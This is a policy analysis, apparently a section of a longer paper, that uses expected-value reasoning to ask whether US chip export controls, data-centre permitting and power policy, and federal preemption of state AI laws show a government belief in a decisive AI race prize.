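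The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales in China. Nvidia told investors that officials expected this share but had not published a regulation requiring it. If Nvidia had earned the $8 billion a quarter it had hoped for, the government would have collected $1.2 billion a quarter. That is very little for the United States, so the fee alone can hardly explain the reversal. Lobbying by Nvidia and talks with Beijing, which had restricted exports of rare-earth minerals in April, are more plausible reasons.

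### Selling the H200

The H20 was a weak chip by American standards, but in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that sales of the chip to China will not exceed half of the units shipped to American customers and will not delay American orders. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

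The 25 percent is a tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a commentary from a data-centre services company. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, and those bound for China have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can tax them as imports.

These terms fit the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much less demanding aim than the largest possible lead. China may buy limited numbers of the previous generation of chips while American companies use the next one. A government that wanted to maximise its lead would have set the limit at zero instead of 50 percent.

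The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. Concern about smuggling through intermediaries might explain this difference, and so might a wish to keep sales where Washington can inspect and tax them. Fear of a Chinese lead does not explain it, because the company could train the same models in either place.

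### What approving a sale implies

Suppose Nvidia asks to sell $20 billion of chips to China and the government charges 25 percent, which yields $5 billion. The president values everything else the sale would bring, such as goodwill in trade talks and a grateful company, at $15 billion, but thinks that it would lower the country's chance of winning the prize by one percentage point. With V again standing for the value of the prize, approval makes sense only if

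0.01 × V < $5 billion + $15 billion,

which means that V must be below $2 trillion. The table shows how this ceiling moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| Government's fee | Other gains | Fall in the chance of winning | Ceiling on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% ($5 billion) | $15 billion | 1 point | $2 trillion |
| 15% ($3 billion) | $15 billion | 1 point | $1.8 trillion |
| None | $15 billion | 1 point | $1.5 trillion |
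| 25% ($5 billion) | $5 billion | 1 point | $1 trillion |
| 25% ($5 billion) | $45 billion | 1 point | $5 trillion |
| 25% ($5 billion) | $15 billion | 5 points | $400 billion |
| 25% ($5 billion) | $15 billion | 0.1 points | $20 trillion |

The fee hardly matters here, despite the attention it has attracted, because abolishing it lowers the ceiling by only a quarter. The fall in the chance of winning matters far more, and it is also the number outsiders know least about.

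We can calculate how much the sale could lower the chance of winning and still be worthwhile. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion of goods and services a year, and a permanent advantage over every rival should be worth at least one year's output. A president who values the prize at $30 trillion can approve a $20 billion sale only if it lowers the chance of winning by less than about 0.07 percentage points, or one chance in 1,500. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $20 billion buys about 670,000 H200s. The case for chip controls rests on the idea that computing power strongly affects who leads in AI. If it does, it is hard to see how that many chips could have an effect below this threshold.

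So a president who approves sales on this scale probably doesn't believe in a decisive AI prize, unless they doubt that the chips would help China much or think that selling them would help the United States win. Actual sales may be smaller than $20 billion, and permission to apply for a licence doesn't guarantee that chips will be delivered. But the January 2026 terms allowed large sales in principle, and they are the clearest evidence in the history of the controls against a strong form of this belief.

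### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in a foreign data centre, and until late 2026 American rules covered this only partly. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the gap, according to Introl. The administration acted in November, with a rule that took effect on the 19th.

The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting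 a Chinese customer's work across several sites. The rule also covers operators that bought chips for another purpose and later rent them to Chinese customers. Existing operators above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

BIS also extended licence requirements to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that intermediaries would pass them on, but it exempted many sales to American-owned companies there. The same rule formally abolished most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

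This control perhaps fits a belief in a decisive prize better than any other chip control. It measures computing power in bulk, which suits a concern about training powerful models, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. A weapons laboratory could do useful work with a few hundred H200s, so a threshold of 760 is a poor way to deny computing power to an army, although other rules cover military users. However, the threshold is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips or more that companies use to train the most capable models, and it will also catch many ordinary businesses.

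By then, the political benefits of a strict rule had also changed. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule appeared amid worldwide attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense congressional oversight. A president facing hostile hearings gains from looking strict, whether or not there is a prize. But Trump was also close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which gave him some personal reason to avoid a rule that threatened the company's sales in Southeast Asia. It's difficult to say which consideration was stronger.

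Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Allison's model of organisational routine therefore fits this rule poorly. The council is part of the White House, and the Treasury Secretary had led trade talks with China in 2025, so people who understood the likely harm to those talks helped to write the rule. If they expected Beijing to object and went ahead anyway, the rule is stronger evidence of the administration's priorities than a routine BIS update would be. But the public record doesn't show what they thought the rule would achieve.

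### The defence bill

Congress was meanwhile preparing to limit the president's discretion. In July 2026 lawmakers added three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got one of them, his AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate version of the bill (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*).

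The Act would bar sales to China of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Scott had not publicly supported them before December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The final text of the bill had not appeared by December 4.

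Even these measures would allow H200 sales case by case. Legislators who believed that chips would permanently decide the contest would have reason to ban both generations, though they may have settled for the ban they could pass. The ban's 18-month length is also ambiguous. In Gan's model the whole takeoff takes that long, so someone who expected it to begin soon might think a short ban was enough. But someone who only wanted to keep China one generation behind would choose a similar period, because Nvidia will have newer chips by the time the ban ends.

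The bill also had opponents in the president's party. In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued for passing the NDAA without provisions that would harm the chip industry. Supporting the chip measures therefore had some political drawbacks, but when Scott endorsed them, anger at Nvidia meant that opposing them had drawbacks too.

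### Enforcement on a small budget

Scott came closer than most officials to claiming that AI offers a decisive prize. On December 3, 2026, he opened a Senate hearing on export controls by saying that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner. He spoke of preserving American "dominance for generations to come" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), though he also described the race as a source of opportunity for ordinary Americans.

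BIS, the office that is supposed to protect this advantage, is small. It has several hundred employees, and Congress gave it about $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and roughly $235 million in 2026. That budget covers controls on all kinds of exports, from machine tools to chemicals, so only part of it goes to AI chips. The $5 billion fee from the hypothetical sale would pay for the bureau for about 21 years at its 2026 budget.

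Smugglers have taken advantage of weak enforcement. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had long denied that anyone was diverting the company's best chips to China, but he told a Senate committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers containing them into the country. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) gives a timeline for one customer, the Singapore company Megaspeed. Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

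Part of the difficulty is that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell the machines to data centres, which rent them to customers Nvidia has never met. Huang called finding out who these users are "a real problem for the world", as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, that helps locate its chips, but Huang said not every customer or country would accept it. He maintained that the company had complied with the law, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

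More enforcement is cheap and would obviously be useful to a government that believed in a decisive AI prize, so failing to fund it is evidence that a government doesn't hold that belief. Suppose that doubling the bureau's budget, at a cost of $235 million, would raise the chance of winning by one hundredth of a percentage point. A government that declined would value the prize at less than $2.35 trillion. If the extra inspectors also caught people smuggling other goods, the ceiling would be lower.

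BIS's budget may be small for less damning reasons. Congress sets it, and officials may have asked for more than they got. BIS might struggle to train twice as many inspectors in a year, and the government can shift some of the work to companies, as it does by making exporters certify their customers. These reasons could explain a slow increase, but they don't explain as well a budget in the low hundreds of millions four years after the first chip rules, when members of both parties describe the stakes as immense.

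If officials knew that weak enforcement was letting many chips reach China, they must have expected the ban to improve the chance of winning by less than its text implies. Accepting the commercial losses for a small improvement suggests that they valued the prize highly or wanted to appear tough. The low enforcement budget makes the second explanation more likely.

### Denial, bargaining and dependence

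A wish to deny China military technology explains much of the early record, including the stated purpose of the 2022 rules and the special treatment of military users. But it does not explain the sale of H200s, because a chip that can train a commercial model can also help an army. The H200 decision is therefore evidence against a purely military motive as well as against a belief in a decisive AI prize.

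Trade bargaining explains the reversals better. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists. Six weeks later, its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that change for a year. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* explains that in return China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium and other minerals to American users. Washington gave up a technology control for a concession, as in the earlier example of a trading partner's offer.

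A government that believes in a decisive AI prize could have made this exchange too. American manufacturers need these minerals for weapons and electronics, and a long shortage might have done more harm to the country's chances in AI than a few unlisted subsidiaries could.

The United States might sell AI chips to China even if it believed in a decisive prize, because selling may be a way to win it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology, but not its best ones. Huang made a related argument to the Senate, that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chips. If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, their money does not go to Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, and their engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips. Washington could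 cut off the supply later, whenever it chose.

An official who believes this may expect the sale in the example to raise the United States' chance of winning the prize rather than lower it. Suppose the official thinks the $20 billion sale is equally likely to lower that chance by three percentage points, by helping Chinese laboratories catch up, or to raise it by two, by weakening Huawei. The expected loss is then half a point, and the ceiling on V rises from $2 trillion to $4 trillion. If the possible gain is also three points, the expected loss is zero and approving the sale sets no ceiling on V.

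The dependence strategy works slowly, while chips are useful to the buyer as soon as they arrive. The strategy makes most sense for someone who thinks the contest will last many years. Someone who expects an 18-month takeoff to begin soon should worry more about the computing power China gets now. The strategy also requires Chinese cooperation, and Beijing has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

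The terms of the H200 sales also don't look like an attempt to create dependence. The White House told Mollman and Feldman that its policy was consistent and that the most advanced chips must go to American developers. That fits the ban on Blackwell sales and the 50 percent limit. But a seller who wanted Chinese developers to rely on the H200 would try to keep it cheap and plentiful. A 25 percent charge and a limit on quantity give Chinese buyers a reason to look for another supplier.

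## Faster permits and power for data centres

The US government uses chip controls to slow down China's AI companies, and permits and power policy to speed up American ones. A company can't train AI on its chips until it has a building and a great deal of electricity. The largest planned campuses need several gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright says that putting data centres on federal land will help the United States win the AI race. If the government believes that the race has a decisive prize and that electricity will determine who wins it, it should want electricity from every available source.

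### What holds up a data centre

Local governments decide whether a site's zoning allows a data centre. Federal environmental review comes next if the project uses federal land or money, or needs a federal permit. The agency in charge then writes either a fairly short environmental assessment or a full environmental impact statement, which can take years. A private data centre on private land may need neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* explains that no single federal requirement applies to all data centre energy projects, and that state rules may reach further than federal ones.

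Getting a grid connection is often slower. Before a large customer can connect, the utility or regional grid operator studies whether the existing lines and transformers can carry the extra load. If they can't, somebody has to build new ones. In PJM, the grid region that includes much of the mid-Atlantic, a large data centre that wanted full service would probably have to wait for every necessary upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. New power plants wait in a separate queue. A developer can build a private gas plant instead, but that requires turbines, a pipeline and air permits.

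Federal permits are therefore only one of several obstacles. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the industry has so far obtained enough electricity, though expansion may get harder. This limits how much any federal fast track could have raised the country's chance of winning the prize.

### Fast tracks under two presidents

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The executive order told the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land for gigawatt-scale AI data centres and help them get permits and grid connections (American Public Power Association). Biden aimed the order at frontier AI, which fits a belief in a decisive prize. But he also required tenants to obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, so solar power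 generated at noon would not count towards electricity used at midnight. He may have thought that clean power was quick to build, but if he had cared only about speed, he would have let developers choose their power sources.

Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and issued *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) in its place. It covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and the equipment that supplies them. AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises its main tools as lighter regulation, federal land and financial support. Trump dropped the clean-power condition and listed the generating equipment that qualifies for help: gas turbines, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, and other sources that can run on demand,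 but not wind or solar.

The order also steered data centres towards FAST-41, a federal programme created in 2015 that coordinates agencies and sets a timetable for a project's permits. The first data centre joined in April 2026, more than eight months after the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026). The Permitting Council, which runs the programme, says the project was an addition to a campus in Richmond, Virginia, that already had four buildings; the developer had built those four without FAST-41.

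Congress made a broader change in December 2026 with the law described in the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026) reports that it changes permitting under four environmental statutes and extends federal authority over interstate power lines. The law speeds up both renewable and fossil fuel projects. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour, according to Heatmap's *The Big Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill Is Headed to Trump's Desk*. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) describes unions and the clean energy industry on one side, and environmental and tribal groups on the other.

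This law can be explained without assuming that the government believes in a decisive AI prize, because wind developers, gas companies and construction unions can all support it. The White House promoted it by promising faster permits, lower costs and more American jobs.

### Data centres on old nuclear sites

The Energy Department owns large sites where the government once made material for nuclear weapons. Some already have transmission lines and water supplies, and in 2025 the department listed 16 that might suit AI data centres. It has since announced major projects at three of them, in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina. None of the three had a working AI data centre by late 2026.

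The Ohio project, at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, is the largest. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease there for about 8 GW of computing capacity. The developers plan 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation, which would be the largest fossil-fuel power plant ever built in the United States, according to Raw Story's *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026). Federal officials chose the shorter environmental assessment for the project and planned to complete it in under six months, from July 10 to December 23.

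Other approvals will take longer. The federal Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) listed January 29, 2027, as the expected end of the campus's federal reviews. Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ohio regulators were still considering the first 1.7 GW of gas generation. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* gives 2028 as the target for the first 800 MW of data centre, a tenth of what OpenAI has leased. That target may be optimistic, since Gearino's *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (2026) reports that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the power plant.

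The other two projects are further behind. The developers at Paducah, Kentucky, expect to complete a 1.8 GW campus in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). In July, World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported that the government had only chosen a company to negotiate a lease with at Savannah River, South Carolina.

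These dates don't fit an imminent contest. If Gan's 18-month takeoff began in 2027, it would end before Portsmouth's first phase had run for long and well before Paducah opened. The projects make more sense for a government that expects AI to need electricity for decades.

The projects also bring large ordinary benefits. Private investors are to put more than $100 billion into Paducah, where the Department of Energy expects 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican in the House, said he had personally lobbied for the project and that local and state officials strongly supported it. According to Oil & Gas Watch, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to finance the Ohio campus as part of a trade deal that lowered American tariffs on Japanese goods. A president who saw AI as just another growing industry would be glad to announce either project.

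### Connecting to the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power sales and transmission between states, while the states decide which power plants to build and close. According to FERC, Wright directed the commission in October 2025 to consider new rules for connecting "large loads", generally customers that need more than 20 megawatts. The proposal covered factories as well as data centres.

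FERC did less than the administration wanted. In June 2026 it told regional grid operators to fix their own rules and put them on a "short leash" (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). The orders covered six regions and five categories of reform, according to the law firm Linklaters. Five operators submitted proposals in November. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, calls the changes sweeping. PJM, for example, wants to study new customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Neither the orders nor the proposals had yet shortened the wait for a connection.

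In an earlier order, issued in December 2025, FERC told PJM to create new kinds of service for data centres built beside power plants. Such a data centre can connect before grid upgrades are finished if it accepts that PJM may interrupt its supply.

PJM also wanted to be able to curtail large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026, saying that it intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The rejection helped data centres, but FERC's concern for state powers also limits what Wright can get from the commission. His directive is evidence of his own priorities, and the slow results mostly reflect the law and the commission's caution.

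### Emergency orders for old power plants

The administration has moved much faster to keep old power plants open. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a plant to run during an emergency. POWER Magazine (2026) counted 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and early April 2026, and estimated that they had delayed the retirement of at least 4.4 GW of coal capacity. The grid operators had not asked the department to keep these plants open.

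The department says it is preventing blackouts. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand* (2026) describes the orders as a response to growing demand, especially in summer and winter peaks. But in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected that justification for the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. The judges noted that the state regulator and the grid operator had both approved the plant's closure and found that new sources would more than replace its output, at lower prices. The court held that the emergency power covers a serious shortage that needs immediate federal action, and that long-term planning belongs to the states.

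Two months later, Wright issued a seventh order for the same plant and asked the full court to rehear the case (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant*). Persisting after a defeat in court can signal strong belief, but here the belief may be about coal rather than AI. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that the department's shifting reasons make the orders look more like attempts to prop up the coal industry than emergency measures.

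If the orders are meant to keep the coal industry going, they help it little. IEEFA, an energy research institute, calculates that plants under the orders burned less than 1 percent of the coal that American power plants used in the same period. The administration may still value the orders because they show coal workers and owners that it supports them.

### Who pays

Electricity customers pay for the emergency orders. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that opposes them, puts the total at more than $600 million by November 2026, according to Daly. IEEFA had counted at least $300 million by mid-May, rising by more than $30 million a month, which would give about $480 million by mid-November. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that Campbell's owner says it has spent over $300 million on that plant alone. If 20 million households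 split the Sierra Club's $600 million, each would pay $30 over a year and a half. Few voters would notice that, so the president loses little politically by issuing the orders.

The effect of data centres on electricity bills is harder to measure. They can raise bills by competing for scarce generating capacity and by needing new lines that other customers help to pay for. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the region's 2025–26 capacity auction, in which the grid operator pays power plants to be available. But large customers can also lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growth in demand tended to reduce average electricity prices in American states between 2019 and 2024. Most of that period came before the largest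 AI campuses, so it may be a poor guide to their effect.

Trump's answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to pay for the power that their data centres need. The Department of Energy presents the Paducah campus as an example because its 2 GW of gas generation and its batteries would exceed the campus's needs. State regulators still have to approve the power agreement. A company that builds its own power plant may also rely on shared lines and pipelines, and other customers could have to pay part of the bill if it closed the data centre early. FERC's June orders addressed some of these risks, according to its public guide, *Cost Transparency and Customer Protection Initiatives*.

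Oil & Gas Watch reports that the first gas plant at Portsmouth could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and nearly 2,400 tons of pollutants that harm health. More than half of the people living within three miles have low incomes, and the county's cancer rate is the ninth highest in Ohio.

Developers had cancelled more than 100 data centre projects in 2026 by early December after significant local opposition, according to Heatmap. Those projects were worth over $260 billion in proposed investment, about two and a half times the figure for Paducah. Some developers may have had other reasons to cancel, and some will build elsewhere. Even so, opposition on this scale is a serious obstacle to rapid expansion.

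The administration is using federal land partly to get around these opponents, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). But the new permitting law leaves local zoning alone, and Heatmap notes that states and towns can still ban data centres temporarily. Congress could probably have gone further. In 1996 it limited local control over mobile-phone masts, although nobody expected that technology to make a country permanently dominant. Data centres bother their neighbours much more than masts do, and overriding those neighbours would lose votes. So far neither Congress nor the president has accepted that loss, and their restraint is better evidence about whether they believe in a decisive prize than a permitting law that many industries wanted.

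### Turning down wind power

On his first day back in office, Trump suspended new federal approvals for wind farms. He also declared a national energy emergency, but left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy. In December 2025 the Interior Department halted work on five offshore wind farms already under construction, citing national security. Their combined capacity is about 5.8 GW, more than the coal capacity the emergency orders had kept open by April. The largest is off Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. By early February 2026 judges had let work on all five resume.

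Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department halted the wind farms, also said that because of the energy emergency "we've got to keep every plant open" (quoted in a discussion of coal in e-mc2.gr's *Unpacking Trump's Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*).

The administration's main argument against wind and solar is that AI needs power at all hours, and they can't guarantee it. The concern has some merit, since five offshore wind farms averaging 40 percent of their maximum output would supply about 2.3 GW on average but might supply almost nothing on a calm day. A coal plant in good repair can run when needed. But this is a reason to build gas plants or batteries alongside wind farms, and the Paducah plan already includes up to 2.6 GW of batteries. It is a weak reason to stop partly built wind farms. Even intermittent power from them would save fuel and charge batteries, and it could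 be available years before Paducah opens.

If a president halts wind projects, the adoption inequality puts a rough upper limit on how much he values the prize. Suppose the halt lowers the country's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, and the halt's ordinary benefits, including the approval of supporters who dislike wind turbines, are worth $2 billion to him. The halt then makes sense only if the prize is worth less than $2 trillion to him. If he thinks AI companies will get all the power they need from gas anyway, the halt doesn't affect the race and sets no limit, but then he can't also think the country is dangerously short of electricity for AI.

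Trump accepted faster approvals for renewable projects when he signed the permitting law. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had urged his party to reject it partly because it would not limit the president's campaign against renewables, according to Heatmap. The law may make wind farms easier to build without changing the president's attitude towards them.

### Energy policies older than the AI boom

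Trump and his officials favoured fossil fuels before AI's electricity use became a concern. Trump fought a plan for wind turbines near his Scottish golf course before he entered politics. In 2017 his first energy secretary, Rick Perry, proposed a rule to FERC to support coal and nuclear plants in the name of grid resilience. Perry used the same power that Wright used in 2025 to propose rules for large loads, but the commission did not adopt Perry's plan, according to the Compute Law Blog. Before joining the cabinet, Wright ran a fracking services company and sat on the board of a nuclear company. In 2023 he denied that the world was in the middle of an energy transition.

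The emergency orders, the halt to wind farms and the choice of equipment in the July 2025 order all follow these earlier preferences. The same officials would probably have done much the same without an AI boom, so the likelihood ratio for these policies is close to 1. AI gave them a new argument, and perhaps a better one, since electricity demand is growing.

The older preferences don't explain everything. Perry's rule would have helped companies that sell electricity, whereas Wright's directive helps its largest new buyers. There would also be little reason to lease old nuclear sites for computing campuses without AI. But governments elsewhere have also created special zones for data centres, including some with no realistic hope of leading in AI. The prospect of investment and jobs is enough reason for a state to want data centres.

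## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress left states and towns free to turn away data centres, but the Trump administration and its allies want to stop states from regulating the AI that runs inside them. They argue mainly that American developers who must follow 50 sets of rules will fall behind in the race with Chinese developers, who follow one. Preemption costs the treasury almost nothing, yet its supporters have been trying since 2025 to get it through Congress without success.

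### Why it takes a statute

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can pass a statute that forbids states to regulate a subject. Even without an explicit ban, a court will set aside a state law if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's purpose. Occasionally a court finds that Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state rules. Federal agencies can preempt state law too, but only under powers Congress gave them.

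An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, but a judge can block the state's law only if it violates a federal statute or the Constitution, not merely because it conflicts with the president's policy. Nor can a president freely add conditions to grants that Congress has already approved.

A preemptive statute can set a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. A ceiling stops states from imposing stricter requirements than Congress did, and only a ceiling gives companies a single set of rules.

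### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so it would qualify under the Senate's budget rules. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* also lists state lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer advocates among the opponents.

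Cruz then negotiated with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where a state law protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. They agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted such laws and child safety laws. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later because the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

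The opposition was weaker than that vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and once the deal had collapsed, his colleagues had little reason to defend a provision that was sure to lose. Blackburn was not against preemption in general, and by March 2026 she was among the Senate Republicans promoting a national framework, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

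Republicans tried again that November, this time through the annual defence bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump publicly supported the attempt, warning that China would easily catch up if the United States kept a patchwork of state rules. Congressional leaders left preemption out anyway, and Trump signed the defence bill without it, as he had signed the budget bill in July. Signing both bills would be strong evidence against a belief in a decisive prize if state laws had a large effect on the AI race, but if their effect is small, even a firm believer would have signed.

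### The order and the lawsuits

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. In it, he described a race with adversaries "for supremacy" and argued that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win it. He made three complaints about state laws, of which only the first has much to do with China: they create a patchwork that is especially hard on start-ups, they force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and they regulate business beyond the state's borders.

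The order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to deny those states part of their money from a federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It directed other agencies to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that had no conflicting AI laws or agreed not to enforce the ones they had.

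Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption statute, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety, the state's own use of AI, and data centres and computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The data-centre exemption is hard to reconcile with a race in which every month matters. A state that bans new data centres can stop a company from building the computers it needs, whereas most state AI laws only add duties for companies that already have them.

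The task force's first prominent target was Colorado, the only state whose AI law Trump had singled out in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law would have required developers and users of AI systems to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", for example in hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between men and women but allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In its press release, which the law firm Proskauer quotes, the department added that the United States must remove obstacles to developing and using AI if it is to win the race.

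No court ruled on that argument. On May 14, Colorado's governor signed a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's politicians were already trying to rewrite the law before the suit.

Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling leaves the constitutional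 question open, and xAI has appealed.

These are strange first cases for a government that believes it is competing for a decisive prize. Neither state was regulating how companies train frontier models, and a ban on fake nude pictures is unlikely to help China. The Colorado case fits much better with the administration's campaign against diversity policies in universities and companies, and both cases helped a company whose owner has been one of the president's largest donors.

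The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has also offered a theory that a state law making a model alter truthful answers would force its developer to deceive customers, so the federal ban on deception would override the state law. On July 1, 2026, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that applied this theory to Colorado's law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so a court would still have to agree with the FTC.

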